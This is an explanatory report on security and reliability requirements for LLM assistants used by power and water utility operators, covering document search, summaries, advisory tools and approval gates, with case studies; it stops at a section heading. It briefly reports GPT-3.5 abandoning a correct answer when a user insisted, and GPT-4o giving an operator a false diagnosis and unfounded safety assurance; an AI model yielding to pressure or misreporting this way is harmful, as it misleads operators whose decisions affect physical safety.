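# AI Assistants for Operators and Procedures in Power and Water Utilities: Security and Reliability Requirements

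## Control rooms, procedures and the AI assistants used with them

Power and water utilities have begun to give their staff AI assistants that answer questions, summarise documents or recommend actions. These assistants are usually built on a large language model (LLM), which has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a prompt. Staff might ask an assistant for a pump's manual, a summary of a work instruction, or advice about a screen full of alarms. People disagree about how far to trust the answers, and their disagreement is hard to understand without some knowledge of the work.

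### How operators run a grid, a power plant and a waterworks

In a grid control room, a few operators on shift keep electricity supply equal to demand, second by second. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe), and if it drops far enough, protective devices automatically disconnect customers and generators. The operators also keep each line within the current it can carry and each substation within its voltage range. They open and close breakers remotely or telephone instructions to a power station or field crew, and rarely touch equipment themselves. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances 90% of the state's load, across about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

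A power plant control room covers a single site. Its operators start a unit, change its output and shut it down, while automatic controllers hold pressures, temperatures and water levels near their targets. A separate protection system shuts the unit down at once if a measurement passes a hard limit, whatever the operator is doing.

Water systems change more slowly than power grids, and full storage tanks often give water operators hours to respond that grid operators do not have. At a typical treatment works, raw water comes in from a river or reservoir, and a chemical makes the fine particles clump together. Tanks and filters remove the clumps, chlorine or another disinfectant kills the remaining microbes, and pumps lift the treated water into storage. Some small works run unattended at night and send their alarms to someone's phone.

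All three places use much the same chain of equipment. Sensors measure a level, a voltage or a chlorine concentration. Local controllers compare the measurement with a target and adjust a valve or a motor. A supervisory system collects the measurements from many controllers, displays them on the operator's screen and raises an alarm when one crosses a limit. The operator must work out what the alarm means and what to do about it. This is hard because one fault can set off a burst of alarms, most of them consequences of the first, and a faulty or badly set alarm can "chatter", switching on and off for hours. Chandrasekeran (2025), in *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities*, a white paper from the International Water Association, describes operators facing thousands of alarms and long logs, and suggests AI summaries to help them.

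### Where operational technology ends and the office begins

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. Engineers commonly map it with the Purdue Model, which sorts industrial systems into levels from 0 (the physical equipment) to 5 (the corporate network).

| Level | What sits there | In power | In water |
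|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A voltage sensor; a steam valve | A chlorine analyser; a dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers: programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and remote terminal units (RTUs) | The RTU in a substation | The PLC that runs a filter |
| 2 | Supervisory control: SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) or a distributed control system, with the operator's screens | The live diagram of lines and breakers | The display of tank levels and pump states |
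| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians (databases of past measurements) | A plant's record of turbine temperatures | A works' record of flows and doses |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | The document library; maintenance planning | Compliance reports; billing |

OT covers levels 0 to 3. Utilities usually put a guarded buffer network between level 3 and level 4, so that a compromised office laptop has no direct path to a pump.

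LLM assistants are mostly used on the office side. In joint guidance on AI in OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, and seven partner agencies place LLMs "typically" at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the utility's OT network. At levels 0 to 3 they expect older, narrower AI, such as models that predict when a generator will need repair. However, their table also allows for AI at level 3 that gives operators recommendations.

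Some tools already work more directly with equipment data than is typical. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) presented aLLarMa, an early-stage application that lets an operator ask plain-English questions about live or stored grid alarms, at a public webinar in March. A utility can run it on its own server or a laptop without an internet connection.

The Purdue level describes where software runs, which is useful for network security but a poor guide to what the software can affect. An assistant on the office network has no direct connection to any breaker, but it can still affect one if an operator acts on its answer.

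### Controlled procedures

Operators follow written procedures for much of their work, including most of the tasks they rarely perform. Water utilities often call these standard operating procedures (SOPs). A controlled procedure is the current approved revision of a written work instruction, which staff must follow. It is called "controlled" because a named person approves each revision and the utility withdraws the old one from use.

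A procedure for isolating a large pump so that a mechanic can open it, for example, begins with preconditions: the standby pump works, and the storage tank is above a stated level. In the steps that follow, the operator starts the standby pump, confirms its flow, stops the duty pump, closes the valves on both sides and locks off the electrical supply, in that order. A caution appears just before the step it concerns, such as a warning that running the pump for long with its outlet valve closed overheats it. Limits are values that the operator may not exceed, such as a maximum bearing temperature. At a hold point, work stops until a particular person has checked something. Here, a second person confirms that the supply is dead and the pressure is gone before anyone loosens a bolt. The revision number, usually on every page, identifies the version of the procedure.

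An experienced operator may do a routine daily check from memory and consult the text when in doubt. For other work, the operator must have the document in hand and read each step, do it and mark it as done before reading the next. US nuclear plants commonly label these procedures "continuous use". Working this way keeps the steps in order, which matters as much for safety as the steps themselves. In the pump example, locking the supply after the mechanic has started gives no protection. It also helps people who forget parts of a task they do once a year or lose their place when the telephone rings, and the marked-up copy shows the next shift where the work stopped.

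An AI-written summary of a procedure does not have the standing of the controlled procedure. No one has approved it, and it goes out of date without notice when the utility revises the original. The assistant may also have left out, altered or invented something. Whether the summary is useful, and for what, depends on whether the operator goes on to consult the controlled procedure or relies on the summary instead.

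### How an assistant produces an answer

An LLM on its own has no information about a particular utility's pumps beyond what was in its training text. Most assistants therefore use retrieval, in which software finds passages in the utility's own documents and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. Retrieval has three stages.

The first step is indexing, which happens before anyone asks a question. Software extracts the text of each manual and procedure, splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and uses a model to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.

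When an operator types a question, the software turns that into a vector too and looks for the passages nearest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question vector q and a passage vector p:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software ranks the passages and keeps the best few. Many systems add an ordinary keyword search, because an equipment tag such as "P-104" has little meaning for a vector to represent.

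In the last step, generation, the model receives its standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the question as one text, and continues that text a word or part of a word at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one. As CISA and ASD's ACSC note, engineers usually build some randomness into this choice, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

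Each stage can fail. If the index still holds a superseded revision, the assistant may answer from it. If a document is split between a caution and its step, retrieval may return the step without the caution. Even when retrieval returns the right text, the answer may still differ from it, because the model composes new sentences rather than copying. Everything else in the prompt also affects the answer, including the user's mistakes. *Understanding AI Adoption in the Power Industry* (Lee and Hernandez-Mejia, 2026) reproduces a test in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, correctly gave the usual supply frequency for a type of electric heating but switched to a wrong figure when the user claimed to be a professor and insisted.

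Design can reduce these risks. In aLLarMa, EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the LLM and shows the results as a table and a network diagram beside the model's explanation, so an operator can compare them. EPRI claims that the built-in guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" (plausible but false output), but the design doesn't support so strong a claim. The table may well be right every time, but the LLM still generates the explanation, which could be false.

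### Four tasks, separated by what the output can influence

Utilities and vendors call very different things "assistants." It helps to sort them by what happens if an error in their output goes unnoticed.

Finding a document is the least demanding task. The assistant points to a controlled procedure or manual, and the person reads the original. Lee and Hernandez-Mejia describe two US power utilities, one of which, a cooperative, uses a private cloud-based LLM for questions about plant documents. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, has an AI search tool for its records. At a water utility, a technician might ask for the maintenance manual for a particular pump. A poor search wastes time or returns the wrong revision, but the reader can check the document itself.

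When an assistant summarises, the person reads its words in place of the source, at least at first. Examples are aLLarMa's explanation of the alarms at a substation and a summary of the night's SCADA alarms for the morning shift at a waterworks. An omission is much harder to see in a summary, because nothing on the page shows where a caution was left out.

An assistant that recommends actions goes beyond what any document contains, because it proposes what to do based on the current state of the system. For example, an LLM could read grid measurements in an emergency and recommend steps such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system, which ERCOT lists as a potential use, not a current one. Chandrasekeran gives recommended chemical doses as an example for water utilities. The operator can reject a recommendation, and anyone who calls this decision support is relying on the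 operator to reject it when it is wrong.

Preparing an action means that the assistant sets up the command itself. It might draft the sequence of breaker operations that takes a line out of service, or load a new overnight pump schedule. An approval gate, which is software outside the model, then blocks the command until an authorised person, here the operator, approves it. The gate separates this arrangement from autonomy, such as Chandrasekeran's proposal for an AI agent that adjusts pump schedules in real time to follow demand and energy prices, without an operator approving each change. EPRI's second tool, Raphson, also prepares work for approval. It writes a scope of work for an engineer to approve, then runs planning studies on a simulated grid, where mistakes do little harm.

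An update can change the task a product performs. EPRI's 2026 additions to aLLarMa, a tool that explained alarms, include "basic suggested actions", which extend it to giving advice. A utility should therefore record the most consequential task each assistant is allowed to perform and every system it can read from or write to, and should treat any change to that record as a new decision. As evidence, the utility should ask for a configuration that enforces these limits and a test after each update that tries to exceed them. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to specify in the vendor contract when AI features can be turned on or off, and to keep control of that setting themselves.

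### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The available surveys measure the use of AI of every kind, or attitudes to it, but do not count LLM assistants in control rooms. The most reliable figure comes from data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which draws on Eurostat data. It reports that 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the EU used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of companies in all sectors. "AI technology" includes far more than assistants, and only about 9% of companies across all sectors used AI to generate text, speech or code. The share of utilities with an LLM assistant is therefore probably well below 34%, and the share with one in the control room is probably lower still.

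Higher published figures are questionable. S&P Global reports that 35% of energy and utilities companies call generative AI "fully integrated" across the organisation. That is hard to reconcile with a European survey in which about the same share uses any AI at all, and companies' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence of what tools their operators have. Lee and Hernandez-Mejia put "AI penetration" in operations and maintenance at 40%, but the figure appears to measure the share of research papers that involve AI, not the share of utilities that use it.

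There is less data on water utilities. The American Water Works Association surveyed the North American water industry in the autumn of 2025, and its report, *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026), says that 56% of respondents expected some positive effect from generative AI, while 49% had no policy governing AI use. The lack of a policy matters more here, since staff without one can still open a public chatbot. The 2,171 respondents were volunteers, about two-thirds of them from water utilities, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) used a better method, a random sample of 49 large US water utilities, and found that 12 of them (24%) had used some form of AI, mostly in experiments or partial models.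 With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 38%. When the Water Research Foundation called for new research this year, it still described information on the scalability and impact of specific AI applications as limited (WRF, 2026).

AI assistants were used first for document search, and assistants that advise operators are following as prototypes. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, drew on a survey from late 2022 and early 2023 for *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, and its working group chose an assistant for alarms and reporting as one of five use cases. When six grid operators compared their use of AI in September 2024, some already had custom chatbots for subjects such as desk procedures, but automated decision support was still a research topic, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence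 in Power Systems* (2024). A year later, ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, but LLM advice to operators was still on its list of possibilities.

### The question that divides the three views

People disagree about which of the four tasks an assistant should be allowed to do, and on what evidence. Under one view, it may only find and summarise documents and has no part in decisions. Under a second, it may also make recommendations, as long as the operator makes every decision. Under a third, it may prepare actions, provided that an approval gate, not just a written rule, stands between the draft and the equipment.

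CISA and ASD's ACSC write in official guidance that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This does not settle the matter because it is consistent with all three views. They differ on what counts as making the decision when an operator has one minute to deal with forty alarms and confidently worded advice on the screen.

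## The view that assistants should only search and summarise documents

People who hold this view would keep the assistant out of decisions, which avoids the argument about who really makes them. Staff may use it to find and summarise a controlled procedure, a manual or an old repair record. It doesn't advise anyone on what to do next, and it has no link to live plant data.

The case for limiting assistants to searching and summarising documents is that a person can check a retrieved page against its source, and that an assistant with no link to the plant cannot disturb it. The time staff lose to searching is a reason to use an assistant, but not to limit it to documents, since one that also gave advice might save more time.

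### How much time staff spend searching

Diablo Canyon, the Californian nuclear plant with an AI search tool, has over 9,000 procedures and more than nine million records. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant, gives those totals in *Nuclear*, a talk transcript from the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The records go back more than 40 years, and many are scans of microfiche. Zawalick told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that an operational problem can require "hours or days of work" before anyone starts on a solution, because staff must search for terms, download the results to a spreadsheet and analyse them.

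A manager at the PG&E plant estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching documents, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*. The figure is not a measurement. The plant employs more than 1,200 people, according to PG&E's *Introduction and Policy*, a 2026 regulatory filing, so the total is a modest 12 hours or so per person per year, or seven to eight full-time jobs across the site.

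The burden probably falls mostly on engineers and licensing staff, and delay can cost more than their labour. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* describes a problem with one valve that led to a six-month investigation and took people away from their regular work, though searching was presumably only part of the investigation.

How much of this time the tool saves is still unclear. At the launch, PG&E said it would cut searches from hours to seconds (World Nuclear News, *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*, 2024). But Zawalick told Utility Dive that hard data would have to wait until staff had used the tool for some time. She later told Oak Ridge, without giving a number, that productivity had increased "in certain areas". A useful measurement would compare how long staff take to find the right document with and without the tool, including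 the time they spend checking the result.

### Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon

In November 2024, PG&E and the start-up Atomic Canyon announced that the Diablo Canyon plant would install Atomic Canyon's search tool, Neutron Enterprise. They called this the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant.

Atomic Canyon first tried general-purpose models, which handled nuclear jargon poorly. It then used a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train its own models, FERMI, on about 53 million pages of public documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator. FERMI models turn text into vectors, so they find passages but do not write answers. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, told the laboratory that the company built the retrieval model first because an LLM hallucinates when given the wrong content. That order is sensible,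 although an LLM can also misstate the right content.

Atomic Canyon reports that its model places the correct result in the top ten 98% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon* (2024). A person who looks through ten results would miss the right document about once in 50 searches. If the software passed only the first five results to an LLM, the LLM would lack the right document for about one answer in 14. These figures describe the model's first release, before it had searched any of Diablo Canyon's internal records. An outside test would be more convincing, and Atomic Canyon has since agreed to work on benchmarks with Idaho National Laboratory, according to American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*.

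PG&E introduced the tool in stages. It installed eight Nvidia processors at the plant and ran the software there without cloud access, so that sensitive documents would not leave the site. The first users could search only public regulatory records. PG&E planned to add search and summaries of the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025. Staff have used the tool regularly since August 2025, according to a PG&E representative cited in KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026). Starting with public records was prudent, because a leak would have exposed nothing secret and a wrong answer was less likely to concern a job that someone was about to do. Those lower stakes also make a good record in the first stage weak evidence of how the tool performs on procedures.

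Both companies describe the tool's role in a way that fits this view. Zawalick calls it a "copilot" but explicitly not a "decision-maker". Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI to run a nuclear plant at present.

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed body, learned of the deal from the press. After two fact-finding visits, it called the plant's use of AI "positive" and raised no safety concerns. In February 2026 its consultant, Richard McWhorter, repeated what PG&E had emphasised in a demonstration, that people at the plant still make the decisions and check that the tool's information is correct. He saw no significant safety concern but advised the committee to review PG&E's plans frequently because the technology could affect safety. A log of how often users opened the source document would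 be better evidence of checking than PG&E's account.

### Why separation from live plant data matters

To disturb equipment directly, software must be able to send a command or change a value that a controller uses. A document assistant needs neither ability. It doesn't need current measurements either, so a faulty sensor cannot distort its answers and it cannot present an old reading as a new one. If it breaks down, the plant runs as before. (An attacker who reaches the plant through the assistant's network is a separate problem, which belongs with security.)

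Lauderdale adds that a worker whose search fails can "just fall back to the previous way they would search". This is an advantage over tools that staff need minute by minute, if the utility keeps the old databases running and staff practise using them. However, the fallback only helps when somebody notices the failure, and a worker may not notice that a search has returned a superseded revision.

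Separation also makes the assistant less useful. Suppose an operator asks how to isolate a pump while the standby pump is out for repair. Without plant data, the assistant returns the usual procedure, and the operator must notice that the plant does not meet the procedure's preconditions. People who hold this view accept this limitation because they want the person responsible for the job, rather than the assistant, to compare the document with the plant.

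Equipment AI, from another nuclear AI vendor, Nuclearn (2026), does more than search and summarise documents. It combines sensor data with procedures, operator logs and work history to help staff diagnose faults and manage alarms. The company says the product is live at several plants and has improved response times there, though so far this is only a vendor's claim. Such a tool can give more help to someone facing an alarm, but its mistakes are also more likely to concern something that person is about to do.

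### Document assistants at water utilities

None of the measurements above comes from a water utility, so the case for water rests mostly on how well the reasoning carries over.

The argument from separation applies equally to water utilities, since an assistant that searches standard operating procedures does not need a connection to SCADA. The argument from lost time is less certain, because a small waterworks has far fewer documents than a nuclear plant and an experienced operator may know where most of them are. New staff, relief operators and technicians called out at night would probably benefit more.

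The night technician is also the person most likely to work from a summary, because he or she may be at a pump with only a phone while the controlled copy is in an office miles away. A water utility should therefore make sure the controlled copy opens on every device that can show a summary, and should turn summaries off on devices that can't open it.

The utility could run an inexpensive trial by collecting questions that staff asked over the past year and having staff answer half of them with the assistant and half without. It would record how long they took to find the correct current revision and how often they ended up with the wrong one. Diablo Canyon's results would be a poor substitute for this trial because Atomic Canyon trained its models on nuclear vocabulary.

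### How a summary can affect a job

The Markup points out that an incorrect summary would not change the instructions in the underlying document, but the worker may still act on the summary.

In the pump isolation example, an operator reads a summary of the procedure in the morning to plan the work. The summary lists the valves in the right order but omits the hold point at which a second person confirms that the electrical supply is dead. The operator assigns one person to the job and briefs them from memory. The controlled procedure is at the pump, but both of them skim it because they think they already know what it contains. The assistant's omission has removed a safety check, even though the assistant had no connection to any equipment.

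Search results can affect safety too, even if nobody reads a summary. According to Yahoo Finance's *California's only nuclear plant to use AI*, PG&E wanted the tool to help it sift through decades of documents and plan how to manage ageing concrete and systems. Engineers rely on past inspection reports to decide how often to inspect a concrete structure. If the search misses the report of a crack, an engineer, who can check only the pages it returned, may set too long an interval. Keyword searches also miss documents, perhaps more of them, so the tool should be compared with the search system it replaces.

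An assistant that only searches and summarises documents can therefore still affect safety, but only through a person who had the chance to read the original.

### Requiring the controlled copy

Supporters reply that the utility should make sure the person takes that chance. Every answer should link to the controlled copy, and nobody should work from the summary.

Atomic Canyon (2026) says that its newer product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), gives inline citations to source records. Links from an assistant's answers should open the current revision in the utility's document control system, because a link to the text in the assistant's own index may lead to the same outdated revision that produced a wrong answer.

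The rule against working from a summary is harder to enforce because it depends on what people do when they are busy. For procedures that staff must follow step by step, the utility can have the assistant return only the link, so that it relies less on staff discipline. This adds almost no work, since staff have to read every step anyway.

| What the utility should require | What would show that it is met |
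|---|---|
| Every answer about a procedure links to the current controlled revision | After revising a sample of procedures, testers ask about each one the same day, and no link opens the old revision |
| Nobody plans, briefs, performs or signs off a job from a summary | Supervisors make unannounced visits to briefings and jobs and record which document people are using |
| The assistant does not summarise step-by-step procedures | Testers ask for such summaries in many different wordings and get only links |
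| Users open the source before they rely on an answer | Logs show how often a user opened the source after reading a summary |

These measures would catch many errors, but a summary still saves reading time only when the reader skips the original, and then nobody has checked the summary. Readers who open the original every time can check the summary properly, but they lose most of the time saved. Search doesn't have this problem, because its purpose is to get the reader to the original.

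The view is therefore stronger for search than for summaries. A cautious utility could allow search across all its documents and limit summaries to material that nobody follows as instructions, such as meeting records or the history of a part. Even there, it would need to test how often the summaries leave out something important.

### Whether the limit will hold

Tamara Kneese, who directs a technology programme at the non-profit Data & Society, told The Markup that a narrow document retrieval service can be helpful, but that she doesn't "really trust that it would stop there". The vendors' plans partly support her concern. In 2024, Zawalick and Lauderdale had both already told Utility Dive that the tool could later play a larger part in plant operations.

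NIVA, which Atomic Canyon developed with EPRI and two other nuclear industry bodies, became available across the North American nuclear fleet in August 2026. It answers questions about industry documents and searches reports of past events at other plants. A troubleshooting module is due for a pilot later this year. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), an EPRI presentation to an NRC symposium, describes the module's purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions" and lists decision support among the project's aims.

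A plan for dealing with a degraded component is a recommendation, even if every line of it comes from a document. An assistant can produce one without live data, because a user can type in the symptoms. Disconnecting the assistant from the plant therefore doesn't keep it out of decisions, and a utility that wants it only to search and summarise must also limit the kinds of request it answers. Many plants will face this choice. IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year and that most have done so.

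Using the assistant to write procedures would also weaken the view's main safeguard, which is checking summaries against the controlled copy. Jordan Tyman, who oversees the AI project at Diablo Canyon, told Oak Ridge that the next step is to apply the search tool to other processes, including "developing procedures". The check works because people wrote the controlled copy without the assistant. If the assistant drafts the next revision and the reviewer overlooks a missing caution, the mistake becomes part of the approved text, and a worker who follows every rule about summaries will still follow the wrong instruction. A utility that wants to limit the assistant to searching and summarising should therefore keep it out of procedure writing. If the utility allows drafting, it should require a person to compare every step, caution and limit with the previous revision and the supporting engineering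 documents.

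## The view that assistants may advise operators who make every decision

An assistant that only finds documents leaves the operator to work out what is happening and which procedure applies. People who would allow assistants to give advice think operators need the most help with those two tasks. They would give the assistant live data and let it suggest what to do, as long as the operator can reject any suggestion and personally carries out every action.

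### Alarm floods and a more complex grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids, made this case in a November 2024 white paper. Operators face floods of alarms on a grid that is becoming harder to run. An assistant could condense the alarms, summarise an event and recommend a procedure, and the operator would make the final decision.

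In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, researchers led by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, estimate that an emergency like the Texas winter storm of February 2021 can bring transmission operators more than 100,000 alarms a day, against about 1,000 on an average day (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). They based this estimate on the size of ERCOT's network, not on a count of alarms. But even half that number would mean an alarm about every two seconds, and no shift could read them all. The researchers add that utilities have been asking control-room software vendors to fix alarm floods for more than a decade, with little progress.

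According to *eGridGPT*, an earlier NREL report by Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), operators must know NERC's standards, which run to 1,926 pages, as well as regional rules and their own utility's procedures. The report also shows that energy emergency alerts of the most serious grade, which signals an actual shortage, rose from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023.

These figures show that operators need help, but not that an LLM should provide it. Better alarm settings or an extra person on shift might help as much. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to check whether an established tool meets the need before they consider a new AI system.

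The argument for an LLM is that it could help with more of the operator's reasoning than an alarm filter can. In the later NREL report, Choi and colleagues describe how an operator handles a problem. The operator collects measurements, checks them against limits, works out the cause and considers what will happen if nothing changes. The operator then finds the right procedure, weighs the options with colleagues, issues an instruction and checks the result. Document search helps with finding the procedure, while an advisory assistant could help with every step before the instruction.

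The same report cites the psychologist Gary Klein, whose work on firefighters and others suggests that experienced people often decide by recognising a situation they have met before. Operators have little to recognise in a rare emergency, so advice should be most valuable then. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a slide presentation from the same laboratory, also places the greatest need for assistance in emergencies, and ERCOT expects recommendations to help its operators during "critical moments". But an operator who has never seen the situation and has little time will also find it hard to notice when the advice is wrong.

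Few control rooms were close to using such advice in 2024. In NERC's survey for its white paper, 30% of the 47 respondents reported a ban on public AI tools. On a scale from 0 to 5, writing log entries averaged 1.35 and generating switching orders (the written sequences for opening and closing breakers) averaged 1.08, though with so few responses the difference between them means little. A slightly earlier CIGRE survey had 109 participants. Both surveys are now useful mainly as a record of where the industry started.

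### What the national cyber agencies advise

The December 2025 joint guidance on AI in OT is the most authoritative official text on this question. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies "encourage" utilities to follow the guidance, but it is not binding.

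The agencies accept decision support in principle, as their table of Purdue levels shows, but the table entry refers to "AI models" in general, so it doesn't clearly cover advice from an LLM.

They warn against using LLMs to make safety decisions because, they write, AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, which would give operators incorrect information to decide with. Their warning covers only decisions, but their reasoning applies equally to advice, because an operator who acts on a false statement can do the same damage as software that acts on it. A utility that accepts this reasoning should therefore limit what an LLM may advise on, as well as what it may decide.

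The agencies use "safety" here to mean only physical safety, where control systems could harm people or property. Their examples include systems that deliver chemical agents and the control of wastewater treatment. A recommended chlorine dose clearly falls within this meaning, but a suggestion about which generator to run for the lowest cost usually doesn't.

For "passive" AI, which only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest in Section 4.1 of the guidance that engineers and operators put each recommendation through the utility's existing change management process, its normal review before anyone alters equipment or settings. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. For such AI, they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in.

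The same section advises utilities to compare how often a system raises false warnings with how often real faults occur. This matters because faults are rare. Suppose one hour in 100 contains a fault, and an assistant catches 95% of faults but gives a false warning in 5% of normal hours. In 1,000 hours it would give about 10 correct warnings and 50 false ones. An operator would learn to distrust it, even though it is right in 95% of hours.

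Change management suits maintenance advice, such as a recommendation to replace a bearing next month, and the worked example in section 4.1 is a maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. In an emergency, nobody has time for a formal review. The agencies' section on training is more useful for a control room. There they suggest that staff practise checking AI output against something independent, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or what a person at the equipment can see and hear.

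### When advice amounts to a decision

The distinction between advising and deciding is clearest when the operator has all the facts and plenty of time, and less clear in a control room, even when the operator gives every instruction.

Suppose an assistant reduces a list of 1,000 alarms to five. The operator decides what to do about those five, but the software has already decided that the other 995 can wait. If one of those 995 reported a dangerous pressure, leaving it out was a safety decision that no person made.

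When time is short, a recommendation can amount to a decision. An operator with a minute to act may have time to accept the advice or do nothing, but not to work out an alternative. A practical test is whether the operator could reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the information on the screen in the time available. If not, the assistant made the decision in practice, even if the job description assigns it to the operator. Experiments can show how often operators actually reject bad advice.

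### eGridGPT and its simulation check

NREL, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, designed eGridGPT to advise operators of large transmission grids. It combines an LLM with a digital twin, which is a computer model of the grid that starts from current measurements and calculates what would happen after a change. Choi and colleagues describe eleven steps, which reduce to six:

1. The operator asks a question while live measurements and the results of routine grid calculations stream in.
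2. The LLM interprets the question together with the data and drafts suggestions, which the operator can't yet see.
3. The digital twin simulates the suggestions, and the software passes on only the most viable.
4. The operator assesses these and can add complications, such as a failed communication link, for the twin to simulate.
5. The software removes any option that could cause serious disruption, such as a large outage after the disconnection of a critical line.
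6. The operator reviews the options that remain and decides.

The simulation is the strongest part of the design. If a suggestion would overload a line, a power-flow calculation can show this, however confidently the LLM words the suggestion. Control rooms already have much of what such checks require. NERC's standards require transmission operators to carry out a real-time reliability assessment every 30 minutes, according to PNNL, another US national laboratory. They use tools such as contingency analysis, which calculates the effect of losing a line or a generator.

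However, the twin is only as accurate as its data. In their later report, Choi and colleagues describe a common mismatch where a switch appears open although measurements show power flowing. A twin that starts from the wrong switch position could pass harmful advice. It also cannot check anything outside the model, such as whether a crew is working on the line or whether the LLM has quoted the right procedure.

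The filters in steps 3 and 5 have the same problem as condensed alarms. They protect the operator from bad options but could also remove the best one without the operator knowing. The utility should require a list of rejected options with the reason for each, at least for review after the event.

Choi and colleagues say they leave the final decision to a person because eGridGPT is "not legally accountable" and cannot carry out its own suggestions. These reasons explain who answers for the decision, but they don't show that this person would notice a bad suggestion.

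The report tested a different task, matching equipment names. Control-room engineers and planning engineers often give the same equipment different names in their computer models, and staff can spend weeks matching them. Mistral 7B, a small open model, produced matches within a minute. The team then simulated one grid event with the matched data and got power flows and frequencies very close to those from the control room's own model. Automatic matching could save engineers a lot of work, but the test did not measure the quality of advice to an operator.

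The team also planned to test eGridGPT on NERC's certification exams, which human operators must pass. Passing would show general knowledge, but not that its advice suits a particular utility's network at a given time.

### EPRI's alarm tool

aLLarMa, EPRI's alarm application, began with a narrower job than it has now. EPRI's *Real Time Operations*, a list of the institute's research on the subject, describes it as a prototype for querying alarm and operational data, which EPRI planned to apply to real data in 2025. A related EPRI project stores operational data in a graph database, which records how items are connected as well as the items themselves. With such a record, software can trace alarms at several substations to one failed line between them.

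The list includes no test results for aLLarMa, but a utility could test this kind of tool with little work. The question "Which breakers opened between 02:00 and 02:10?" has one correct answer, which a direct search of the alarm records will find. The utility could ask several hundred such questions about its own past events and compare the tool's answers with the search results.

The suggested actions that EPRI added in 2026 are harder to grade because experienced operators may disagree about the best response. A high score on alarm questions would be little evidence that these suggestions are good, so the utility should test them separately.

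### A reactor test rig without nuclear fuel

A team at Texas A&M University connected an LLM to physical equipment. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a rig in which four electric heaters, with a combined power of 15.7 kilowatts, replace nuclear fuel. Pumps move water through three loops that transfer the heat, and a motorised rod imitates a reactor's control rod.

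When an operator types a question, software reads the rig's sensors and calculates values such as total power. It adds a digital twin's forecast of what the requested change would do. It then labels the numbers and sends them with the question to GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The model's standing instructions include the rig's limits of 80°C for the water loops and 200°C for the heaters. The reply appears on the operator's dashboard.

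The team printed one full exchange. The rig was idle at about 26°C, and the operator asked what would happen if it had to supply 1.89 kilowatts of electricity. GPT-4o recommended gradually moving the rod from fully inserted to about 66% while keeping temperatures within their limits. The advice was sensible, although the rod position and the limits were already in the text GPT-4o had received.

However, part of the reply was wrong. The assistant compared the idle rig with the forecast for a running one and wrote that the low temperatures in the second loop suggested "inadequate heat transfer" from the first. The heaters were off, so there was no heat to transfer. At a real plant, this error could lead someone to look for a fault in a working heat exchanger.

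Lim and colleagues report that the assistant gave detailed guidance, such as moving the rod in 5% steps with 30-second pauses, but the printed reply contains no such instruction. In the same case, the digital twin predicted 1,096 watts of electrical output when the true value was 1,889, an underestimate of 42%. The software didn't pass that prediction to GPT-4o, which assured the operator that the rig could safely meet the demand.

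The team also gave the assistant impossible readings, such as negative flows. They report that it flagged them, but don't say how many times they tried this or how often it worked. They conclude that LLMs can be effective "digital advisors" in nuclear facilities, but the one exchange they print contains a mistake and is far too little evidence for that conclusion.

### How little a few scenarios show

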